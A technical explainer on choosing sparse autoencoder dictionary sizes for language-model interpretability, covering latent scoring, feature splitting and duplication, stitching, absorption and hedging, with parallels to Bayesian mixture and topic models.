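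As Heap and colleagues note, these results don't show that SAEs trained on real networks find nothing. Other controls give clearer results. When Paulo and colleagues used an SAE with random weights on a trained network, its median fuzzing score was only 0.55, so researchers can at least use the scores to identify an untrained dictionary. Checking which latents recur across seeds also helps, as Gerasimov and colleagues showed in an experiment with a random GPT-2. Someone who wants to cite better scores as a reason for a larger dictionary could also train both sizes on a randomised copy of the network. If the scores rise just as much there, the rise is not evidence for the larger size.

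### Sampling latents for the comparison

Scoring every latent is rarely necessary, but a small random sample is too noisy. Individual latents' scores in the Gemma dictionaries have a standard deviation of about 0.14. With 100 latents from each dictionary, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.02, about two-thirds of the 0.03 difference in fuzzing scores. With 500 latents from each, the standard error falls to 0.009, not counting the extra noise from rerunning the labelling and judging.

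The sample should cover latents of every frequency. One can sort the live latents into bands, such as those active on more than 1 in 1,000 tokens, 1 in 1,000 to 10,000, 1 in 10,000 to 100,000, and fewer, and draw 125 from each band of each dictionary. Comparing the sizes within bands reduces the advantage a dictionary gets from simply having more rare latents. The average for a whole dictionary is then

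$$\bar{s} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\, s_b$$

where $n_b$ is the number of latents in band $b$, $s_b$ is their average score and $n$ is the number of latents in all bands. Rare latents need a lot of text. A latent that activates once in a million tokens needs about 140 million tokens to provide 40 passages for the label and 100 for the test. Any latent with too few examples should appear in the results as unscored, because leaving it out would flatter the larger dictionary.

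The examples used to write and test each latent's label should come equally from every decile of its activation strengths. Half of the non-activating passages can be random, and half can be ones that activate latents with similar directions. Reporting scores for the two halves separately shows how much a good score depends on easy comparisons. An intruder test on the same latents helps distinguish bad labels from incoherent latents.

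Coherence should be reported with a measure of diversity, because a model can raise its coherence by repeating a few narrow topics. Girrbach and Akata, whose merged SAE topics stayed fairly coherent from 50 to 500 topics, report both for this reason. They measure diversity as the average distance that one topic's top words would have to move in an embedding space to match another's. Diversity alone is just as misleading. At 500 topics, the model with the most diverse topics had an average coherence rating of only 18 out of 100, down from 70 at 50 topics. For an SAE, a simple measure of diversity is the share of latents whose cosine similarity to every other latent in the dictionary is below 0.7.

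The user can combine these measures into a count of coherent, distinct latents. Suppose that in a dictionary of 16,384 latents, 90% have enough examples to score, 60% of these pass a chosen threshold, and 95% of those that pass are distinct. That gives about 8,400 latents. If the shares for a dictionary of 131,072 are 70%, 65% and 80%, the count is about 47,700. The larger dictionary has 114,688 more latents and about 39,300 more that are coherent and distinct, a yield of 34%. Like the yield of shared latents, this figure helps the user weigh the gain from a larger dictionary against the extra latents to sort through.

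## When a larger dictionary splits or duplicates a concept

A count of coherent, distinct latents can still overstate what a larger dictionary adds. If a small dictionary has one latent for cheese and a larger one has latents for cheddar, mozzarella and blue cheese, the three are coherent and distinct, but the small dictionary already covered much of what they detect. To judge the larger size, the user has to find out which extra latents represent something new, which split a concept the smaller dictionary already had, and which repeat other latents.

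### Tests for splitting and duplication

One can find candidates for splitting by comparing the decoder direction of each latent in the larger dictionary with its closest match in the smaller one, and candidates for duplication by comparing it with its closest match in its own dictionary. If two unit-length directions have a cosine similarity of $c$, the part of one that is orthogonal to the other has a squared length of $1 - c^2$. That is 2% of the total at a similarity of 0.99, 10% at 0.95 and 51% at 0.7. The usual threshold of 0.7 therefore works for finding related latents, but a similarity of 0.95 or more is a better standard for duplicates.

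Activation overlap helps tell the candidates apart. In this invented example, the cheese latent of a small dictionary is active on 10,000 tokens:

| Latent in the larger dictionary | Active tokens | Shared with the cheese latent | Share of its own tokens | Share of the cheese latent's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheddar | 1,500 | 1,450 | 97% | 15% |
| Cheese | 9,900 | 9,700 | 98% | 97% |
| Wine | 4,000 | 400 | 10% | 4% |

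The cheddar latent is a child of the old latent because nearly all its tokens also belong to the old latent, but they are only a small share of that latent's tokens. The old latent has split only if no latent in the larger dictionary still covers cheese as a whole. Here one does, so the larger dictionary has kept the concept and added detail.

Peng and colleagues used similar ratios to find parents and children within one dictionary of 131,072 latents. At least 70% of the child's activations had to fall within the parent's, with an allowance for small samples, and at most 50% of the parent's could fall within the child's. The overlap also had to be at least five times what would be expected by chance. They found 114,762 pairs, including some that form a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. The same cut-offs are a reasonable starting point for comparing two dictionaries.

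Measuring overlap can miss duplicates, because two copies of a latent may activate on different inputs. A further test is to remove one latent, refit the activations of its neighbours on the inputs where it was active, and measure the error. The latent was redundant if the error hardly changes, but it was adding something if the error clearly rises, even if its direction was similar to another latent's.

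### Stitching one dictionary into another

In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a latent in a small dictionary activated on base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, it was split into three latents, for letters, digits and encoded text. A year later, another Anthropic team found that a larger dictionary had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one lacked. Larger dictionaries evidently both split existing concepts and add new ones, so the question is how much they do of each.

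Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, measured this by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, a method they call stitching. They trained eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on one layer of GPT-2 small. An added latent keeps its own encoder and direction, and its output is added to the existing reconstruction. The error falls if the latent carries missing information, but if the smaller SAE already represents the same thing, the reconstruction includes it twice. For example, a correct reconstruction of (3, 0) becomes (6, 0), with a squared error of 9.

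An earlier post, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* by Bussmann and Leask, gives the counts for adding each latent of the 1,536-latent SAE to the one with 768:

| Closest similarity in the smaller SAE | Latents | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 879 | 281 | 598 |

By this threshold, 43% of the larger SAE's latents were new. Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of them activated on "make sure". Its closest match was a latent for "suggest", "note" and "report", with a similarity of only 0.35. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7, so differences between training runs explain little of the 43%.

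The threshold is less reliable for the similar latents, because about a third of them also lowered the error. Some may carry new information in the half of their direction that isn't shared at a similarity of 0.7. The L1 penalty also makes activations too small, so adding more of the same direction can sometimes lower the error. On two Gemma 2 2B dictionaries, the best threshold was 0.4, so it needs to be reset for each model.

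Latents in the larger dictionary that are similar to latents in the smaller one have to replace them instead of being added alongside them. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents above the similarity threshold and swapped each connected group as a whole. Most swaps raised the error slightly but lowered L0. A larger dictionary can therefore use part of its extra capacity to describe the same information with fewer active latents.

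This also makes it easy to misread results from a stitched dictionary. Bussmann and Leask built one from the new latents of several SAEs and retrained its decoder. With about 40,000 latents, it reconstructed better than their ordinary SAE with 98,304, but L0 had also risen. A stitched dictionary of 10,485 latents had about 110 active per token, compared with 44 for an ordinary one of 12,288. Comparing stitched and ordinary dictionaries at equal L0 would be fairer.

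### Latents that combine other latents

Some latents in the larger SAE each resembled several in the smaller one, which simple splitting doesn't explain. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with just one. The larger dictionary is sparser but has no latent for blue alone.

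To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of their 49,152-latent dictionary. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, with about four active for each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

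Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and that users should choose a size for their task. The evidence that small dictionaries miss latents is strong, but the evidence that large ones contain mostly combinations is weaker, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. A network could also have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction happens to lie near those for scientists and Germans. The breakdown would then reflect how the network arranges its features and wouldn't show that the Einstein latent is a mixture.

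### The theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues propose a theory that is more optimistic about large dictionaries. It assumes that every activation is a sparse sum of fixed directions, called atomic features, which are different enough that no small set of them nearly cancels out. If the inputs cover enough combinations of features, any smaller dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly must sometimes activate at least twice as many latents.

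Real dictionaries are usually too small to hold every feature. The recovery principle says that such a dictionary still learns the most common ones, and that a larger dictionary keeps these and adds rarer ones. It requires three further conditions:

- **Sparsity and fit.** The SAE may use as many latents per input as there are active features, and its error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible.
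- **Separate appearances.** Every feature sometimes appears without any other given feature.
- **Varying strengths.** The strengths of the active features vary freely, without bunching at particular values.

If feature $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of inputs, and the features are in order of frequency, a dictionary of size $m$ is certain to recover it when

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $m$. In words, the feature must be common compared with all the features that don't fit in the dictionary put together.

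This guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall as $1/i^2$, those beyond $m$ sum to about $1/m$ on the same scale, so even with $C = 1$ the condition covers only the first $\sqrt{m}$ features. That is 64 features for a dictionary of 4,096 and 362 for one of 131,072. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs trained on simulated data recovered far more, so training can probably do better than the proof guarantees. The proof still gives a reason to expect common latents to survive as the dictionary grows.

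Parent and child concepts violate the second condition, because a child never appears without its parent. Peng and colleagues prove a separate version of the result for families of one parent and two children. It guarantees that the latents activate on the right inputs, but not that their directions are exactly right. For example, if "dog" always comes with "pet", several pairs of directions describe the same activations equally well.

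### Pets, dogs and cats

Their example of such a family has features for pet, dog and cat, at right angles to one another. Half the inputs are pet + cat and half are pet + dog, and every active feature has a strength of 1.

With one latent, the best direction is $(2\,\text{pet} + \text{cat} + \text{dog})/\sqrt{6}$. It reconstructs both kinds of input as

$$\text{pet} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{cat} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{dog}$$

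with a squared error of 0.5. This latent is active for every pet, so it looks like a pet latent, although its direction is a mixture.

With two latents, the best directions are $(\text{pet} + \text{cat})/\sqrt{2}$ and $(\text{pet} + \text{dog})/\sqrt{2}$. The error falls to zero with one active latent per input. But no latent activates for pets in general any more, so the concept has split.

With three latents, the dictionary can have one each for pet, cat and dog. This restores the pet latent, and the error is again zero. But each input activates two latents instead of one, and the L1 norm of its activations rises from 1.41 to 2. An SAE with a strong sparsity penalty would keep the split version and use the third latent for something else.

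The varying strengths favour the third solution. For an input of 2 pet + 1 dog, the two split latents leave an error of at least 1/3, even if both are active, while the three separate latents reconstruct it exactly. Recovering the parent thus requires enough latents, enough of them active on each input, and data in which parent and child vary separately.

### What happened as the dictionaries grew

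Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two text-embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Nemotron, using about 90 million texts. They trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, and raised the number of active latents, $k$, from 32 to 128 as the dictionaries grew. They counted a latent as persistent if it had a one-to-one match, at a similarity of 0.7, in every larger dictionary. They also replaced some of the smaller SAEs with $k = 128$ versions and left the larger ones unchanged.

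| Dictionary size | Gemini | Gemini, k = 128 | Nemotron | Nemotron, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 43.2% | 50.6% | 41.0% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 58.7% | 69.4% | 63.6% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 39.3% | 38.9% | 41.5% |

At a dictionary size of 4,096, about 70% of latents persisted through five larger dictionaries. At 32,768, the rate fell to 48.5%, although those latents had to match in only two larger dictionaries. Splitting is probably not the main reason for the lower rate, because retraining at the same size with a new seed reproduced only 54.5% of the Gemini latents.

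Frequent latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. Larger dictionaries also had about as many broad latents as smaller ones, plus a longer tail of narrow ones. K-means clusters on the same data became smaller as their number grew, because k-means assigns each text to only one cluster, so a text in a cluster for cheddar can't also belong to one for food.

Peng and colleagues followed particular concepts using three hierarchies of labels, based on the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the classification of species. For each label, they chose the best single latent on half the data and tested it on the other half. Average F1 was highest with dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of all three hierarchies.

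Some parent latents activated less often at middle dictionary sizes, then recovered at larger ones. The table shows the best latent for words that begin with "a" on Gemini, and the share of words with each longer prefix that activated it.

| Dictionary size | k | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

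At a dictionary size of 2,048, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of those words instead, which is also a case of absorption. At 131,072, the dictionary had both the narrow latents and a general one. Peng and colleagues call this mesoscale splitting because it happens only at intermediate sizes.

The dip disappeared when they trained the smaller dictionaries with $k = 128$ as well. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. If a concept splits, it therefore makes sense to try raising L0 before changing $m$, which may be unnecessary.

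A change in sparsity also complicates the claim that parents return because the dictionary is large enough. In the original series, $k$ doubled from 64 to 128 at 65,536 latents, so the largest dictionaries had looser sparsity as well as more latents. The rerun fixed $k$ at 128 but used only five sizes and left out the dictionary with 2,048 latents. Training every size with $k = 32$ would show whether size alone can bring a parent back.

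### Can both accounts be right?

Both teams found that larger dictionaries keep many of the smaller dictionary's latents and add new ones, but they disagree about whether the mixtures are a permanent feature of SAEs or a sign that the dictionary or its L0 is too small.

Leask and colleagues kept the sparsity penalty fixed, and L0 stayed between 42 and 44 as the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 98,304 latents. Under the theory of atomic features, combinations should persist in this setting however large the dictionary gets. Peng and colleagues make the same diagnosis of Anthropic's large dictionaries, where a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge is near latents for other San Francisco landmarks. They argue that these latents share a direction for the city, which should have had its own latent. In their own Gemini dictionaries, the median similarity between latents for "a" prefixes fell from 0.144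 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072, though $k$ also doubled between the two sizes.

But Peng and colleagues tested only text embeddings, with one vector for each text. Leask and colleagues studied tokens at an inner layer of a language model, where neighbouring activations depend on one another and the features may be less tidy. Some of the evidence for atoms is also circular. To show that smaller dictionaries contain mixtures, Peng and colleagues decomposed the smaller dictionaries' directions into latents from the largest one, using those latents as stand-ins for atoms. But those latents might also split in a still larger dictionary.

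A sweep on the residual stream that raises L0 along with $m$ would help settle this, and Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a natural next step. Until such results exist, it is reasonable to expect common latents to survive an increase in dictionary size, but not to assume that a large enough dictionary will undo every split.

### When a mixture has components to spare

Statisticians have a precise theory of what surplus components do in a mixture model. Rousseau and Mengersen, in *Asymptotic behaviour of the posterior distribution in overfitted mixture models*, published in 2011, proved that the outcome depends on the prior for the component weights. With the usual Dirichlet prior, each weight has a parameter $\alpha$, and small values favour weights near zero. Let $d$ be the number of free parameters in one component, such as its mean and variance. *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture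 Models with an Unknown Number of Components* (2015) states the result as follows:

- If every $\alpha$ is below $d/2$, the surplus components empty out, and their weights shrink at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$ as the number of data points $n$ grows.
- If every $\alpha$ is above $d/2$, two or more components tend to merge while keeping substantial weights, so the model contains copies.

A rough calculation shows where $d/2$ comes from. With $n$ data points, a change in the density smaller than about $n^{-1/2}$ is hard to detect. A surplus component can go unnoticed if its weight is below that level, which has a prior probability proportional to $n^{-\alpha/2}$. It can also go unnoticed if it sits close to a true component. If the pair keeps the right average position, the density changes only roughly in proportion to the square of the distance between the two, so they can be about $n^{-1/4}$ apart.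 The prior probability of being that close in all $d$ parameters is proportional to $n^{-d/4}$. Emptying is therefore more likely when $\alpha/2 < d/4$, or $\alpha < d/2$.

For a one-dimensional Gaussian with a known variance, $d = 1$ and the threshold is 1/2. For a ten-dimensional Gaussian with a free mean and covariance, $d = 65$ and the threshold is 32.5, so most ordinary priors would empty the surplus components. *Model Selection for Mixture Models* (2018) suggests setting $\alpha$ to 1/2 in practice, but warns that the choice can still matter in finite samples. That value is exactly the threshold in the one-dimensional case, and *Hyperprior on symmetric Dirichlet distribution* (2017) notes that the posterior is only conjectured to have no stable limit there.

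The theorem also has technical conditions, and it gives no guarantee for one common alternative to the Dirichlet prior, as *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* points out. Like the consistency results for a prior on $K$, the theorem assumes that the components have the right shape.

Topic models have a similar remedy. *Rethinking LDA* (Wallach, Mimno and McCallum, 2009) found that an asymmetric prior on the topic proportions of documents made LDA much less sensitive to the number of topics, while one on the words in topics gave no real benefit. The prior on topic proportions probably helps because a symmetric prior treats all topics as equally common, so surplus topics tend to take a share of the common ones. An asymmetric prior allows some topics to be common and others rare, so a surplus topic can stay small. Learning the prior from the data adds very little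 computation, so it is worth doing before any search for $K$.

### What plays the part of the prior in an SAE

An SAE's latents don't have weights that sum to one, so nothing corresponds exactly to these priors. The sparsity penalty is the nearest equivalent, but it acts on each input separately. An L1 penalty barely discourages duplicates, since one latent with an activation of 6 and two identical latents with activations of 3 give the same reconstruction and the same L1 norm. A TopK SAE does discourage such a pair, because it takes up two of the $k$ places. Neither design penalises duplicates that are active on different inputs.

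The dictionary-learning penalty on each direction's largest activation in the dataset is the closest counterpart of a prior that empties surplus components. A separate sparsity penalty for each latent would correspond to the asymmetric LDA prior. Girrbach and Akata's derivation gives the L1 objective only when every topic's Dirichlet parameter equals 1. Unequal parameters would leave a term under which some latents are expected to be rarer than others.

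Standard training often puts surplus latents to use rather than emptying them, because an extra loss term revives dead latents. When the data contain few new features, the revived latents may split or copy existing ones. Peng and colleagues had to make this term four times as strong for their largest Gemini dictionary, because many latents would otherwise have stayed dead.

### Curved features that keep absorbing latents

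Splitting can also continue without a natural end. Bussmann and Leask found a single weekday latent in a GPT-2 dictionary of 768 latents. Its direction was close to the average of the latents for separate days in a dictionary of 49,152. The larger dictionary also had latents that covered several days. If the days lie on a circle, there is no obvious number of latents to divide it among.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) analyzes how feature manifolds could affect a large dictionary. A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a curve or surface instead of varying along one line. Suppose an SAE covers a circle of radius 1 with evenly spaced latents and uses only the nearest one for each point. The average squared error falls from 0.18 with 4 latents to 0.05 with 8 and 0.006 with 24, with each added latent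 reducing it by less than the one before.

Their model treats training as a choice of how many latents, $n_i$, to give each feature. If feature $i$ has frequency $p_i$ and its loss with $n_i$ latents is $L_i(n_i)$, the SAE minimises

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = m$$

For simple features, one latent is enough, so the SAE learns the $m$ most common ones. Now let the most common feature be a manifold whose loss falls as $n^{-b}$, while the frequencies of all features fall as $i^{-(1+a)}$. The next latent goes wherever it reduces the loss more. Leaving aside the sparsity cost, the two choices balance when

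$$b\,n^{-(1+b)} = i^{-(1+a)}$$

where $n$ is the number of latents on the manifold and $i$ is the number of features found so far. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.05$, a dictionary of 100 million latents balances at about 97 million on the manifold and 3 million features. A simulation by Michaud and colleagues also found only 3 million features with 100 million latents. In their model, the share of latents that find new features shrinks towards zero whenever $b$ is smaller than $a$.

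Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of real manifolds. SAEs trained on the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions had a $b$ of about 0.05, and on some higher-dimensional spheres they kept benefiting from more latents up to at least 10,000. But when the feature's strength also varied, so that points filled a thick shell, the SAEs stopped benefiting at about two latents per dimension, having learned a positive and a negative direction for each axis. This may be because a latent's activation threshold can't distinguish a weak input along its own direction from a strong one slightly to the side. Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength more realistic and say this result is probably the best argument against runaway splitting.

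The value of $a$ is just as uncertain. For two Gemma Scope dictionaries, they sorted the latents by how often they activate and found that frequency fell with slopes of $-0.57$ and $-0.74$. They take this to suggest an $a$ between about 0.5 and 0.7. But by their formula, the slope should equal $-(1+a)$, which would make $a$ negative and put these dictionaries in the harmless regime. Latent frequencies are also a poor guide to feature frequencies, because splitting changes how often latents activate.

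A more direct check is to look for latents with very similar decoder directions. In Gemma Scope dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, Michaud and colleagues found few latents with extremely similar neighbours. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents above a similarity of 0.97, but in the one they examined closely, the neighbours were all dead. An SAE with 7,680 latents on the vision network InceptionV1 had many more close pairs, which could be duplicates or pieces of a manifold. Activation overlap can help distinguish them, because duplicates respond to the same kinds of input, while latents for neighbouring pieces of a manifold respond to adjacent parts of it. If the share of live latents with very close neighbours rises steadily as the dictionary grows, many of the added latents probably represent concepts the smaller dictionaries already covered.

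## When a dictionary loses a concept

Splitting and duplication waste latents, but for someone looking for a particular concept, it is worse if no latent tracks it properly. This can happen in three ways. The concept may be too rare to get its own latent. In absorption, the concept has a general latent, but that latent fails to activate on some cases because more specific latents activate instead. In hedging, the dictionary is so small that a latent mixes the concept with others that tend to occur alongside it. A larger dictionary helps with rare concepts and hedging but tends to make absorption worse.

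### Concepts too rare for a latent

In 2024, Anthropic researchers checked which concepts had latents in three dictionaries for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. They gave the model a short prompt naming a concept, took the five latents that were most active at the end of the prompt, and had the model label each one. A person then judged whether any label specifically described the concept. Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them.

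The researchers then repeated the check for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 names in each category, and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAEs' training data. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a latent at a frequency slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live latents}}$$

The largest dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so its threshold was a little under one occurrence in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need roughly a billion live latents. By the same rule, a dictionary with 105,000 live latents would probably have no latent for a concept that appears once in a million tokens. This estimate is rough, because the researchers tested much larger dictionaries and only concepts with one-word names. Counting names also overstates the frequency of some concepts,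 such as the element lead, because the word has other meanings.

If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, the training tokens required grow in proportion to the number of latents, $m$. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth, about $m^{0.6}$, in the tokens needed for convergence. A large SAE's error may therefore stop improving before the SAE has learned its rarest concepts.

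A dictionary with no latent for a concept can still represent it with a combination of other latents. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" can together identify New York City. This may be enough for reconstruction, but it doesn't help someone searching the dictionary for a New York City latent.

Topic models lose rare themes too. *Word Network Topic Model* (2014) explains that most of them maximise the probability of the observed data, which favours general topics shared by many documents. With a small $K$, a rare theme usually ends up inside a larger one. *Constrained Non-negative Matrix Factorization for Guided Topic Modeling of Minority Topics* (2025) gives the example of mental health in YouTube comments, a rare subject that often takes up only part of a comment.

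A topic model can lose a rare topic even when $K$ is correct. In an example from *A high-reproducibility and high-accuracy method for automated topic classification* (2014), every document is in English, French or Spanish, so there are three true topics. Each language has 20 words, and each document is 10 words long. Once more than about 94% of the documents are in English, a model that splits English into two topics and merges French with Spanish has a higher likelihood than the correct model.

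If each language uses its words equally often, merging French and Spanish halves the probability of every word in either language, which lowers the log-likelihood by $10 \ln 2 \approx 6.9$ nats per document. With 60 such documents in a collection of 1,000, the total loss is about 416 nats. Splitting English more than offsets this loss if it gains 0.45 nats on each of the 940 English documents by fitting chance differences between them.

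*Determinantal Point Processes for Mini-Batch Diversification* (2017) reports a similar failure when LDA was trained on artificial documents with five topics. Standard training mixed part of the rarest topic into another topic and learned the most common topic twice. Training on more balanced batches recovered all five.

Training an SAE on extra text about a rare concept might also work, if the concept's frequency in the SAE's training data matters rather than its frequency in the language model's. The Anthropic researchers couldn't tell which frequency mattered, because the two datasets were very similar.

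### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Absorption affects concepts that do have a latent. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent that seemed to detect words beginning with S but did not activate on "short". A latent for "short" activated instead. Since "short" always begins with S, its latent can represent both the word and its first letter.

Suppose 100 tokens begin with S, and 10 of them are "short". Let $s$ be the direction for beginning with S and $t$ the direction for "short". The two directions are at right angles, and each has a strength of 1 when present. A clean dictionary has one latent for each direction. In the absorbed dictionary, the "short" latent has direction $s + t$, and the S latent switches off on "short".

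| | Clean | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens that activate the S latent | 100 | 90 |
| Tokens that activate the "short" latent | 10 | 10 |
| Total activations | 110 | 100 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Precision of the S latent | 100% | 100% |
| Recall of the S latent | 100% | 90% |

Absorption saves one activation on each of the 10 tokens and leaves the reconstruction perfect. Precision, the share of a latent's activations that are correct, stays the same. The problem shows up only in recall, the share of the concept's cases that activate the latent.

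Chanin and colleagues prove that intermediate degrees of absorption help as well. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The S latent's encoder direction is $s - \delta t$, and the "short" latent's decoder direction is $t + \delta s$. On "short", the S latent then has an activation of $1 - \delta$ and the "short" latent has an activation of 1. Over the 100 tokens, the L1 norms add up to

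$$90 + 10\,(2 - \delta) = 110 - 10\delta$$

so every increase in $\delta$ lowers the penalty. The proof lets the "short" latent's direction grow longer than 1. If we rescale it to length one, as most SAEs do, its activation rises to 1.41 and the total under complete absorption is 104 instead of 100, which is still below 110. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but absorption frees one of its $k$ places for another latent.

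The loss provably favours absorption within this family of solutions, and in experiments on artificial data, training produced it. An SAE with four latents recovered four independent features perfectly. When a specific feature could appear only together with a general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one's latent. Varying the general feature's strength made the absorption partial. With both features at full strength, the general latent's activation was only 0.22, and when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75, the latent switched off.

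The word "absorption" also has a nearly opposite meaning. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses it for cases where specific concepts collapse into a shared direction, so that a latent for fruit remains but the latents for apples, bananas and pears disappear. Absorption rates from different papers may therefore measure different things.

### The first-letter experiment

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption using the first letter of a word, a concept whose true cases they could list. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letter of various words and studied its activations on those words, using public dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They also trained a linear probe for each letter, a simple classifier applied directly to the activations, to check that the activations contained this information. No dictionary's latents identified first letters as well as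 the probes did.

The S latent that missed "short" had an F1 of 0.81. The latent for "short" had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the S latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Removing the "short" latent greatly reduced the model's preference for the answer "S", but had no significant effect once the researchers had taken the probe's direction out of the latent.

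They turned this into a general measure:

1. Find the latents that track a letter, adding another as long as it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all those latents are silent.
3. For each word, estimate how much removing each active latent lowers the model's score for the correct letter relative to the other letters.
4. Count the word as absorbed if one latent's effect exceeds every other's by at least 1.0 and its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

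The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of the letter's words that the probe identifies. If the probe identifies 1,000 words beginning with S, the S latents miss 150 of them, and 90 of those pass the last step, the rate is 9%. The first step keeps ordinary splitting out of the count. For example, one dictionary had separate latents for capital and lowercase L, which a user can easily find and combine.

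Every SAE tested showed some absorption, including L1-penalised and TopK SAEs trained on other language models. In the public Gemma dictionaries, the rate was higher with 65,000 latents than with 16,000, and it rose as L0 fell. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it ignores partial absorption and absorption by several latents together. But first letters may be unusually prone to absorption, since any common word can have its own latent that absorbs its first letter.

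The best latents had high precision and low recall at a low L0, and low precision and high recall at a high L0. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones, well below the 200 or so that decoder similarity suggested for the same model. The best L0 also varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest values.

### Missed cases without labelled concepts

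Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured something close to recall without choosing concepts first. They showed a language model 15 passages that activated a latent, asked it to write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of these also activated the latent. Of the latents they tested in a Gemma dictionary of a million, 1,347 had interpretability scores of at least 0.9, but 82 of these activated on half or fewer of the new passages. People rated 79% of the new passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine examples, so poor imitations don't explain the failures.

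The average score fell as dictionaries grew from 65,000 latents to a million, which fits the first-letter result over a wider range of sizes. But the comparison isn't entirely fair because the test excludes rare latents and those that stop activating when the passage is shortened, which removed 51% of latents at the smaller size and 79% at the larger.

A latent can miss cases for reasons other than absorption. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, reworded texts and checked whether the same latents stayed active in TopK SAEs for GPT-2. For latents active on 0.5% to 5% of tokens, the average chance of staying active fell from 0.645 at $k = 32$ to 0.497 at $k = 128$. It barely changed between dictionaries of 3,072 and 12,288 latents. With a larger $k$, the scores on either side of the cut-off were closer together, so a small change in wording could push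 a latent out of the top $k$.

This complicates the obvious remedy for absorption, raising L0. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, because these SAEs were small and trained on only 10 million tokens. The two problems should look different, because absorption affects particular subgroups, such as the word "short", while latents near the cut-off can drop out whenever the wording changes.

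### Hedging in small dictionaries

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, describe how a sparse autoencoder with only one latent for two correlated features mixes them in that latent. Ideally, the latent would represent only one of the features, but mixing them lowers the reconstruction loss because both are then partly reconstructed.

The tilted latent in the earlier example, where L0 was too low, had the lower loss for the same reason. The limit in that example was on the number of active latents rather than, as here, the total number in the dictionary.

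If a specific feature appears only together with a general one, a stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent hedging, because mixing in the specific feature doesn't make the latent activate more often. When the features were correlated but could appear separately, a strong enough penalty did prevent mixing. When they tended not to appear together, the latent mixed in a negative amount of the second feature, whatever the penalty.

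Giving the dictionary a second latent removes the cause of hedging but makes absorption possible. In data where the specific feature never appears without the general one, going from one latent to two replaces hedging with absorption.

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If an old latent had been hedging, it should lose the part that now belongs to a new latent. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between latent $i$'s decoder direction in the enlarged SAE and in a copy that trained on the same extra tokens without the new latents. The hedging degree is

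$$h = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\|P_{\text{new}}\Delta_i\| - \|P_{\text{random}}\Delta_i\|\Big)$$

where $P_{\text{new}}$ keeps only the part of the change that lies in the space spanned by the new latents, and $P_{\text{random}}$ does the same for 64 random directions. They used decoder directions because absorption changes the general latent's encoder but leaves its decoder alone.

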